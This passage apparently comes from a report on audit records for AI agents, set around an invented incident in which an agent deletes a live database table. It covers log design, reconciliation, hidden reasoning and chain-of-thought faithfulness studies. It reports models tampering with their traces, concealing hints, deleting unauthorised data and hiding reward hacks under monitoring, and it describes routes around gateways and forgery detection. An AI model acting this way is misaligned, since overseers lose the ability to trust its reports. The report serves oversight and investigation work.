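A gateway can record only the calls that reach it. Yuan and colleagues say that Aegis does not defend against calls made outside the software it is attached to, and Shaw assumes that every call goes through the gateway. In the invented incident, that assumption would fail if the agent could run shell commands on a machine with the database password in a settings file.

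The operator can close this route by giving the password only to the gateway and setting the database to refuse all other connections. The gateway should also handle the connection to the database, not only the model's tool calls, so that each statement in a script passes through it separately.

### Who may write to the record

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and in all of them the harness, the software that runs the agent, was the only writer of the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept a log that accepts additions but not changes, though the harness wrote that too. This is like having analysts in a drug laboratory administer their own audit trail.

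It is better to run the recorder under its own account, on a machine the agent cannot control. The team that runs the agent can read the log but not change it, and someone outside the team holds the recorder's keys and controls its settings. The team and the outsider could still collude. The team could also give the agent a new password that lets it bypass the gateway, so the recorder should log changes to the agent's permissions as well as its actions.

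In research that Theodoro cites, some models misreported or obscured what they did in tests, including by tampering with their own traces. An agent should therefore have no permission to add, change or delete entries, or to stop the recorder. Its own account of events is still worth keeping, but only as a statement by the agent. If the agent reports that it deleted a test table, the recorder should store that sentence and take the table's name from the command and the database's reply.

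### Counters and markers

If the gateway numbers every call, a missing entry leaves a gap, as a missing numbered worksheet does in a drug laboratory. An auditor who finds calls 17 and 19 knows that 18 existed, though not what it was. Losing the last few entries leaves no gap, so each session also needs a start marker and an end marker that records the total number of calls. If the end marker is missing, the session may have crashed or somebody may have deleted the end of the log.

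Markers can also show whether a particular step took place. Nian and colleagues point out that if a record contains no approval, either nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. They suggest that marking the start and end of each phase may help to tell these apart, but they consider the problem unsolved.

An operator that controls the counter can drop an entry and renumber the rest before sending any hash to a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the Flight Recorder, which cannot reveal that somebody suppressed one event within a batch. Sending each number to an outside witness as the gateway assigns it would make renumbering harder.

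Theodoro tested how well a counter reveals the number of lost actions, using simulated losses from real agent sessions. For each simulation, a formula gave a range that should contain the true number of actions 95% of the time. When the log lost entries one by one, the ranges contained it 94% of the time. When the log lost 12 consecutive entries, none of them did. The ranges also almost always failed when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, because those actions never received a number.

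### Comparing 412 statements with 415

Auditors of company accounts look for missing entries by starting from an outside source, such as bank records, and checking that each item is in the company's books. An auditor can check an agent's record the same way. Suppose that in the invented incident the recorder has 412 database statements for the session, and the database's own log has 415 under the service account.

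The number of missing statements may not be exactly three, because extra entries on one side can cancel out missing ones on the other. The auditor has to match the statements individually, ideally using an identifier that the gateway attaches to each one.

| Where the statement appears | Number | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Both logs | 410 | These include the deletion of the customer table at 02:14 |
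| Recorder only | 2 | The connection dropped before the database received them |
| Database only | 5 | They have no identifier, so they did not come through the gateway |

The database log also records the address of the machine that sent each statement. Two of the five unmatched statements came from a reporting program that shares the login. The other three came from the agent's machine at 02:13 and match a script the agent had just started. One of them counted that day's new customers in the table the agent was about to delete.

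That count suggests the table was live. If the transcript shows that the result reached the model before the deletion, the operator has a stronger case that the model ignored a warning. The provider can reply that the operator left a way to bypass the gateway. Without machine addresses, the auditor would have had only the shared login and could not have said who sent the five statements. Zhao likewise concludes that no one can say who sent the fourth email, which came from an account that a person might also have used.

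Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on agents' records. They kept a separate ledger, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model and which programs ran. Software compared each record with the ledger in both directions, using rules the researchers had fixed before the records existed. It caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. Readers without a ledger did much worse in a similar test. One of the best AI models flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

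The second record is most convincing if the operator cannot edit it. In the invented incident, the operator runs both the recorder and the database, so it could edit both logs to match. A bank's record of a payment would be stronger evidence, as would an email recipient's log. The model provider's stored copies of the model's calls can also help. In Dai and colleagues' work, these copies matched the ledger exactly, but such copies show what the model requested, not what the database did.

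### Estimating what every log missed

If no outside record is complete, an auditor can use the overlap between incomplete ones to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Suppose one log has 80 actions, another has 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log contains 60% of the actions in the first. If it also contains 60% of all actions, there were 100 in total. The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

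Theodoro tried a version of the method on a live system while repeatedly shutting down and restarting the software that relayed the logs. The 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. If the 23 discarded runs count as failures, the result is too uncertain to show that the method met Theodoro's 90% target.

The method can also fail without warning if the logs tend to miss the same actions. In one simulation, the logs were 20% more likely to miss actions that left no trace in the final state of the system. The ranges then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but were barely wider than before. The method may help an honest operator judge how well its recorder works, but it cannot identify a missing action. It would also be a poor defence against an operator that removes the same entry from every log.

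### "Complete by construction"

Some designs aim to ensure that the system cannot act without leaving a record. Tallam promises a "structured, complete, tamper-evident evidence record" for every decision, and the design blocks an action unless every relevant control confirms that it has applied the decision. This should prevent many losses caused by a failing recorder. But the promise doesn't cover actions that never reach the system, because they produce no decision. Tallam argues for the design's guarantees without formally proving them, and has tested the core of the policy engine but not a full system with a live agent.

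Bindschaedler and colleagues are more cautious and exclude completeness from the Flight Recorder's goals. They suggest that a future version could run the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that lets outsiders verify which software it is running. An auditor could then check that the operator had not modified the recording code. That would be an improvement, but it would not show whether someone had left a second database password on the agent's machine.

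According to an IETF draft that Shaw quotes, examining the records cannot settle whether any relevant action is missing from them. A second record, kept by a separate system, reduces the problem, but an action could still bypass both. An operator can defend a more limited claim, such as "the recorder's log contains every statement that the agent's machine sent to the database between 02:00 and 03:00". An auditor could test that claim against the database's log. In the invented incident, it would fail because the recorder's log is missing the three statements from the script.

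## Is the reasoning an investigator receives the original record?

A recorder can store only what reaches it, and the main providers do not send operators the full text of a model's reasoning. In the invented incident, the live table was called "test" in the agent's visible reasoning, and an investigator would want to know whether the model itself wrote that word. Drug inspectors ask a similar question about a laboratory file, which must be the original record or a true copy with all its content and metadata.

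### What the providers return

By default, recent Claude models return an empty field where the reasoning would be. An operator can request a summary, but a different model writes it, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2. Under every display setting, the full reasoning comes back only as an encrypted block, which the operator can store and send with its next request but cannot read.

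OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, describes much the same arrangement. Operators can request a summary but not the raw reasoning. If OpenAI isn't storing the conversation, the operator receives encrypted reasoning to pass back later. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, operators using models up to Gemini 3.5 can request a summary, which may be empty, and always receive an encrypted signature.

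According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Operators can still get the full text from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks hosts of the company's open-weight models to return the raw reasoning unless a request excludes it.

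| What the operator gets | From which models | Original record or true copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | gpt-oss; formerly Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes, if the operator saves all of it with its metadata |
| Summary | Current Claude, GPT and Gemini models, on request | No, because it leaves out content |
| Encrypted block | Current Claude, GPT and Gemini models | Perhaps, but the operator cannot read it |
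| Empty field | The newest Claude models, by default | No |

Operators may not notice that an agent's reasoning is missing until they open its logs. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports that he expected to find reasoning in the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer, but found only a 600-character signature and no text. He adds that full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement, so some large customers may receive more than the standard settings allow.

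### Why a summary falls short

A summary of a model's reasoning may leave out the part an investigator most needs. Suppose the model had written that the table contained rows from the previous day and might be live, but that the employee had called it test data. A summariser could reduce this to "Deleting the test table as requested", which describes the plan fairly but omits the only sign that the model had noticed a problem. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the operator does not have the original reasoning to check them against.

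The summary is still an original record of what the operator received. If the person who clicked "approve" had read it first, the investigator would need its exact wording, so the harness should store the summary and label it as one. The label matters because some Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. When an operator turns summaries on, Anthropic returns these updates in the same format as summarised reasoning, with nothing to tell them apart. An investigator could mistake a note to the user for the model's private reasoning.

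A missing summary is hard to interpret. Google lists several innocent causes, such as a request too simple to need much reasoning, but a fault can also be the cause. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported a single response with 12 empty summaries.

Token counts give some idea of how much reasoning is missing, but not of what it contained. OpenAI and Google report how many reasoning tokens a model generated, even when they return none of the text. If the count is 4,000 and the summary is 60 words long, the investigator knows that the summary leaves out most of the reasoning.

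### What an encrypted block can prove

An operator can keep an encrypted block for years, but the provider holds the key. In ALCOA+ terms, the block may be original and enduring, but it is legible and available only if the provider agrees to decrypt it.

The reasoning blocks might help to expose a doctored transcript even if no one reads them. When an operator sends the blocks back, several recent Claude models check everything that came before each one. If someone has changed the instructions, the tool list or an earlier message, the blocks after the change fail the check, and the request may return an error. An investigator with access to the operator's account could resend the stored transcript, with the agent's tools disconnected, and see whether it passes. OpenClaw does not save the model's input, but an investigator could test a reconstruction of it in the same way.

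GPT-6.2 has a similar check. OpenAI removes a piece of reasoning if someone has edited the text before it, and the operator can see why. But deleting a whole item, such as a message refusing permission, does not by itself trigger removal. Both checks exist to keep conversations consistent and deter copying, so an investigator would have to test them carefully before relying on them in a dispute. A harness that tidied old messages for innocent reasons could also fail these checks.

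### How long the original survives

An investigator who wants the provider's copy may have only a month to ask for it. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It then deletes them unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Employees cannot read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in some cases, such as after an automated flag, and the company records each access in a log the reviewers cannot modify. The policy applies to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

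Neither page specifies whether raw reasoning counts as an output. Anthropic bills reasoning as output, which suggests that it might, but billing it that way doesn't commit Anthropic to keeping the text.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, and its main developer interface normally stores responses for at least 30 days. The company lists prompts and responses as examples of what the abuse logs may contain, but does not mention reasoning. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the abuse logs. The encrypted block in the operator's own files may then be the only lasting copy of the reasoning.

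OpenAI and Anthropic are also moving stored data towards their customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing a system that sends the company only a narrow safety signal. The data stays on the customer's systems, or with OpenAI, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a similar service that lets banks and other businesses store monitoring data in their own cloud accounts.

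These arrangements protect confidential data, but they could weaken the evidence, because they may leave no readable copy outside the operator's control.

### Why providers withhold the text

Anthropic says that summaries give users the benefits of reasoning while preventing misuse. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* also cites safety as a reason for showing users only summaries of the reasoning of two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini.

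Another concern is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of a better one. Raw reasoning would be especially useful for this because it contains the steps as well as the answer. OpenAI says it removes reasoning when a conversation moves to another organisation or a less capable model, partly to prevent distillation.

There is also an argument that hidden reasoning makes better evidence. If customers read every line, a provider has a commercial motive to train the model to make its reasoning look careful and polite. The text might then reveal less about how the model reached a decision. (Whether even untouched reasoning gives the true causes of an action is a separate problem.)

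These are good reasons not to show raw reasoning to every customer, but weaker reasons to deny it to an independent investigator after a serious incident. Drug makers' records also contain trade secrets, and inspectors still read them. A provider could keep the original under seal and disclose only the part that covers the disputed action. Occasional disclosure would put less pressure on the model's training than constant reading by customers, and would give rivals little to copy.

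### Does reasoning belong in an audit trail?

In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues ask developers to log reasoning traces as well as actions. They treat action logs as a way to investigate what an agent did, and monitoring its reasoning as a way to scrutinise how it decides. Bindschaedler and colleagues, however, deliberately leave reasoning out of the Agent Flight Recorder.

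The first is that reasoning is unstable, because it varies between providers and model versions. This makes it hard to fit into a fixed set of fields, but a recorder can save the text with a label for its type and the model's version. The instability is also a reason to log the reasoning, since nobody can count on generating the same text again.

The second reason is that reasoning may expose private data or intellectual property. Reasoning can contain customer details, but so can a database query or an approval screen, and the Flight Recorder stores both. The encryption that can protect those records would also work for reasoning.

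Finally, they say that providers may forbid logging by contract, though they give no example. The providers' documentation describes mostly technical barriers to logging readable reasoning. For instance, several Claude models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic requires operators to return reasoning blocks unchanged while an agent is using tools, so an operator that manages its own conversations has to store the blocks at least briefly. Whether it may keep them for years depends on its contract.

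None of these objections justifies discarding reasoning the operator has already received. But Bindschaedler and colleagues are right that the core of the record should not depend on it. The reasoning might help explain why the agent mistook the table for test data, but an auditor does not need it to decide whether the deletion broke the operator's rule.

### Can a rerun replace the missing text?

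If the original record is gone, rerunning an agent that uses a closed model would produce only another summary. The new summary would probably describe different reasoning, since Gruber and Hilgert found in their study of OpenClaw that identical inputs can leave different traces.

| Source of variation | What someone would have to save |
|---|---|
| Random choice of each token | The sampling settings and the random numbers used |
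| Assembled input | The exact instructions, messages, tool descriptions, memory notes and earlier reasoning |
| Outside services | Every reply from a database, website or other tool, in order |
| Numerical differences between machines | The hardware, the software versions and how the provider grouped requests |
| Changes to the model | The exact version of the model and its reasoning settings |

If a rerun had a 99% chance of choosing the same token as the original at every step, its chance of reproducing a 500-token passage would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Some models let an operator reduce the randomness by changing the sampling settings, but the newest Claude models accept only the default settings.

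The original input is hard to restore because it includes the earlier encrypted reasoning. Reasoning blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one, and OpenAI removes reasoning that comes from another organisation. An outside investigator who reran the session from a separate account would therefore be testing the model without some of the text it originally had. To avoid this, the operator would have to lend its account, or the provider would have to run the test.

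The database is a different problem because the customer table no longer exists. The investigator could have the harness return the saved replies instead of contacting the database, which would also prevent a second deletion. But if the agent sent a query it had not sent the first time, the harness would have no saved reply to return.

The numerical differences come from rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Real chips keep more digits but still round, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests they are processing. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards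 may then differ.

Providers control several of these conditions, so an operator cannot guarantee an exact rerun by keeping better logs. Reruns can still provide evidence about what the model tends to do. If the agent deleted the table in 40 of 100 reruns, and in none after the investigator added the word "live" to the table's description, the original description probably contributed to the mistake. If the agent never deleted the table in 100 reruns, the record of the deletion could still be accurate. An event with a 3% chance on each run would fail to appear in 100 runs about one time in 20.

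The investigator should fix the number of reruns in advance and keep every result. Otherwise an operator or provider could repeat the test until the model produced a result that supported its case, as drug laboratories have retested failing samples until they passed.

### Checking which model wrote a text

The provider might claim that another model wrote the disputed text, or that the operator edited it. An investigator can test this without reproducing the text. They give the stated model the saved input, feed it the recorded text one token at a time, and note the probability it assigns to each recorded token before seeing it. Most of these probabilities should be high if the stated model wrote the text, and they should be lower if a different model did.

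The strength of the result depends on the text's length and on how similar the candidate models are. In this illustration, the typical probability is the geometric mean over all the tokens.

| Typical probability under the stated model | Under the other model | Length of text | Odds favouring the stated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 12 tokens | About 5 to 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 200 tokens | About 400 billion to 1 |
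| 0.80 | 0.79 | 200 tokens | About 12 to 1 |

An investigator can therefore separate two quite different models almost perfectly from a long passage, but not from a short delete command. Two versions of the same model may be hard to distinguish even with 200 tokens. The method requires the right input. It also assumes that one of the two models wrote the text, so the result would be misleading if a person or a third model wrote it.

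The same probabilities can help find edits. By default, recent Claude models sample only from the most likely tokens, which together account for 99% of the probability. A recorded word outside that group would be suspicious, because the model should almost never have been able to choose it. A careful forger could avoid detection this way by picking a likely word, and "customers_test" might well have been one.

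An investigator can do all of this independently if the model's weights are open. With a closed model, only the provider can calculate the probabilities for the original version. The provider is a party to the dispute in the invented incident, so an independent expert would have to supervise the test on the provider's computers before the provider retired the model.

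## Do reasoning traces tell the truth about why an agent acted?

Suppose the provider in the invented incident hands over the model's complete original reasoning, and it does call the customer table "test". The investigator now knows what the model wrote before it deleted the table, but not whether a belief that it was a test table caused the deletion. The model might have picked the table for another reason, such as its place at the top of a list, and written "test" only because the employee had used the word.

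A reasoning trace is faithful if it states the factors that produced the action. Researchers often assume that traces are faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this assumption, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can simply look up a model's reasons, so researchers supply one themselves and check whether the trace mentions it:

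1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask the question again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to that option, they infer that the hint caused the switch.
4. They read the trace to see whether it mentions the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose traces mention the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they arranged the answers to sample questions in a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted to match, but their explanations mentioned neither the pattern nor the authority.

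*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with six kinds of hints on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

| Kind of hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A remark that a Stanford professor favours option A |
| Consistency | An earlier answer, presented as the model's own |
| Visual pattern | A mark that singles out one option |
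| Metadata | A block of details about the question, with the answer among them |
| Grader hacking | The code that will mark the question, which shows the option it accepts |
| Unethical information | A notice that the model has gained unauthorised access, followed by the answer |

Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an investigator should not treat a long, careful-looking trace as a sign of candour.

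The test can make models look worse than they are, because a model may switch answers by chance, in which case there is no influence for the trace to disclose. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without any hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. Anthropic's researchers later corrected for random guessing, but METR argues that the correction is not enough when a model has already ruled out one or two options.

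A trace can also be unfaithful by omission, even if everything in it is true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint tests to incompleteness. Drug regulators make a similar distinction in ALCOA+, which lists "accurate" and "complete" separately. But an omission may mislead an investigator looking for the cause of a deletion as badly as a false statement would.

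### Newer models

In a study published in March 2026, Young tested the six hints on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. Averaged over the models, disclosure was lowest for consistency hints, at 35.5%, and sycophancy hints, at 53.9%. The sycophancy figure matters for agents because an agent that defers to a mistaken employee is responding to much the same influence.

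A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. A more mundane explanation is that answers are short and nobody asked the models for their sources. Either way, an operator who keeps only the agent's final message loses most of the disclosures.

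These percentages also depend on the method used to classify the traces. Young cites an earlier study in which three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 traces. A trace may name the hint but then present the answer as the result of independent work, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as disclosure.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using only questions that each model could usually answer. The researchers hid a wrong answer in the metadata as a hint, and all eleven models chose that answer more often than they did without the hint. The researchers then took the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without disclosing it, and subtracted the share on which it chose the same answer without the hint. The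 difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.

Models that follow hints more often don't necessarily conceal them more often. Gemini 3 Flash was the most easily swayed of the eleven models but ranked in the middle for concealment, while GPT-5.5 concealed the most but was only moderately easy to sway. Some of these models' developers normally return only summaries of the reasoning, so a hint missing from the text a researcher reads may have appeared in the full reasoning.

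Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected cases in which a model took a blatantly illogical step and carried on as if it were sound. The researchers then tested whether models could recognise these errors when shown their own work in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 questions on which a person had confirmed such an error. It also flagged 40 questions without a confirmed error, so the result is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the strongest models know they are being illogical.

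### When the influence comes through a tool

An agent gets much of its information from files, databases and saved notes rather than from the user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the source of information affects what a model discloses in its reasoning. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also receives evidence of the user's politics, either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. The evidence is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model has to infer them.

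The researchers then looked for answers that matched the user's views and checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than looking for a bare mention. All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when the same words were in the user's message. This gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded the decision less often for raw material than for a summary.

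Instructions helped only a little. A system prompt that told the models to cite their sources of information narrowed the gap for seven of the 15. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the gap narrowed mostly because silent tailoring became more common when the evidence was in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

Some reasoning traces that didn't mention the user's views may have been accurate, because each scenario had only two sides and an answer could match those views by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not eliminate it, by counting only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without the evidence. If models pay less attention to tool results, coincidental matches would also explain part of the gap. The researchers also wrote the tool call into the conversation themselves, so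 the models were not choosing their own actions as a working agent does.

Even so, the finding is a problem for an investigator. In the invented incident, the model could have picked up the word "test" from the employee's instruction, an old memory note or a comment in the database. The trace is more likely to reveal the influence of the instruction, which the investigator can already read, than that of the note or the comment.

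Agents report what they are about to do much more reliably than why. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had agents play Texas Hold'em in a simulator that could calculate a reference action for every decision. When the agents had to put their decision in a labelled field, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted it 0.7% of the time and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. When software extracted the decision from free text, the apparent rate of contradiction was 22% to 26%, largely because the software misread the text.

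The link between the reasoning and the decision was weaker. In about a third of the errors by Claude Haiku 4.5 that Wang could interpret, the agent restated a rule correctly, estimated the inputs correctly, and then reached a conclusion that contradicted the rule. A trace in the invented incident might contain "never delete live tables" and "this table has new rows today", followed by a decision to delete the table. The investigator could see from the trace what the agent decided, but not why.

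One remedy is to move the important step out of the reasoning and into a tool call. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested whether a model's final output depends on an intermediate result, and found a gap between the two in eight models on four sets of tasks. When the models had to pass the intermediate result to a tool, the gap almost disappeared. An operator could make the agent call a tool that looks up whether a table is live, and have the gateway refuse the deletion unless the tool returns "test". The recorder would then hold the lookup and its result, so the investigator would not have to infer from the trace whether the agent had checked.

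### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Hint tests may underestimate how faithfully traces reflect a model's reasoning, because most of the hints are very simple. A language model produces each token with one pass through its network, and it can use a hint like "the answer is A" within a single pass, without writing anything about it. A longer calculation may not fit into one pass, and the model then has to write down intermediate steps and read them back.

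Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) build on this in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. As Dhoot and colleagues explain, the paper distinguishes reasoning that justifies an answer the model has already settled on from reasoning the model needs to find the answer. A justification can leave out the true cause, but when the model needs the reasoning to reach an answer, it has to write some of the calculation in the text.

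A test on Gemini models replaced the simple hint with a puzzle. For example, the hint might be that the answer is (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23, D is 3, and A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on. The sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hinted option is C. The models followed these hints only slightly more often than chance, and when they did, the trace often included the calculation.

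Dhoot and colleagues got much the same result on their wider set of models. For most of them, the rate of following a complex hint without showing the calculation fell close to chance. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 38 percentage points above chance to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always did so openly. The experiment cannot show whether the other models could not work out the hint silently or were just less inclined to follow it once they had to spell it out.

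METR ran a larger test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. METR used difficult maths problems with whole-number answers, which made lucky guesses unlikely, and kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. It then added 131 different hints, from plain answers to brainteasers buried in an email exchange. To find out which hints required written reasoning, METR asked each model to solve only the hint and answer immediately.

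METR collected 21,272 runs in which a model used a hint it could not have worked out without writing out the steps. Only three of the traces plausibly left out both the hint and those steps, and METR suspects it may have mislabeled even those three.

This is strong evidence that hard calculations show up in reasoning traces, but METR's definition of faithfulness is generous. In one of its examples, a model gets the sum 7 + 8 × 2 from a hint but writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. METR counts this as faithful in its relaxed sense because the trace contains the calculation. Traces were unreliable even for complex hints under the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the hint.

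METR's relaxed definition works well for detecting whether a model is covertly misbehaving. It works less well for assigning responsibility, where the dispute may be entirely about where an instruction came from. If an agent followed an order in a malicious file and wrote that the user had asked for it, the trace would still pass the relaxed test as long as it included all the steps, and the investigator would wrongly blame the user.

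The protection also shrinks as models improve. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much accuracy each model lost when it had to answer a puzzle immediately. On multiplication of large numbers, GPT-5.5 lost 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8 lost at most 12. One model may therefore need to write out its work on a task that another can do without it, and a result for last year's model does not carry over to its replacement. Encouragingly, models often wrote out their work even when they didn't need to. The rate of following a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and puzzle type.

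The mistake behind the invented incident was probably simple. Matching the employee's words "test data" to the wrong table doesn't require long reasoning, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the true cause appears in the trace. METR warns that simple behaviour, such as letting an applicant's race or sex influence the review of a CV, may leave no sign in the text. A more elaborate act, such as finding a database password, writing a script to get around a permission check and then cleaning up afterwards, would be easier to investigate because the agent would probably have needed to plan it in writing.

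### What training can do to a trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls reading traces a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. It is fragile because little ensures that models will keep writing in a way people can follow. According to METR, the opportunity could end if models become able to do harder tasks without writing, if developers adopt designs that do not reason in words, or if training makes the text stop conveying the model's reasoning.

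Dhoot and colleagues saw smaller shifts of this kind in OLMo-3, a model whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. After training on worked examples, the model followed a planted answer 19% of the time, and 43% of those cases counted as concealed. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between pairs of answers, it followed the planted answer 15% of the time, but the concealed share of those cases rose to 57%.

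The traces also changed in style. The earlier version typically found the right answer, noticed that it conflicted with the planted one, and wrote that it was giving in without knowing why. The later version tended to reinterpret the question until its own derivation led to the planted answer. An investigator would probably spot the first kind of trace immediately, but the second reads like an honest technical judgement. These results come from one family of models on 100 questions, so other models may develop differently.

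*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a more direct demonstration, a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, also called a reward hack, is a way to earn a good score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

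Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. But features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the traces might have concluded that the penalty was working.

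Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

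The reliability of a trace depends partly on events long before the incident. An investigator would need the provider to disclose whether it had ever graded the model's reasoning, and even an honest answer could be wrong, since Google graded its model's reasoning by mistake. The traces alone also did not reveal the shift, which Google found by examining the solutions.

### How much is a mention worth?

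An investigator can use the rate at which agents disclose what influenced them to estimate roughly how much a trace should change the investigator's mind. Suppose the investigator thinks an old memory note is equally likely to have influenced the agent or not. In 200 such cases, the note would have influenced the agent in 100. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a factor it had used 25% of the time. At that rate, 25 of those 100 traces would mention the note. If we assume, without a measurement, that agents mention a note that had no influence 2% of the time, two of the other 100 traces would also mention it.

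The note had an influence in 25 of the 27 traces that mention it (93%) and in 75 of the 173 that do not (43%). A mention therefore raises the investigator's estimate that the note had an influence from 50% to 93%, while the lack of one lowers it only to 43%.

The same calculation can be written with odds:

odds after a mention = odds before × (mention rate if used ÷ mention rate if not used)

Here the ratio is 25 ÷ 2, or 12.5, which turns odds of 1 to 1 into 12.5 to 1. For silence, the ratio is 75 ÷ 98, or about 0.77. The table keeps the assumed 2% and replaces the 25% with newer measurements. The last two rows use the share of shortcuts that Google's model did mention.

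| Source of the disclosure rate | Rate | Probability after a mention | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 25% | 93% | 43% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest in Young's study | 39.7% | 95% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest in Young's study | 89.9% | 98% | 9% |
| Google's penalised run, at the start | 88.8% | 98% | 10% |
| Google's penalised run, at the end | 63.6% | 97% | 27% |

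A mention of the note is about equally strong evidence in every row that the note mattered, but the strength of an omission as evidence that it didn't varies a great deal. An omission is fairly good evidence for the best model in Young's study and close to useless for the worst. In Google's run, training raised the probability that the note mattered when the trace omitted it from 10% to 27%, without making a mention much less convincing.

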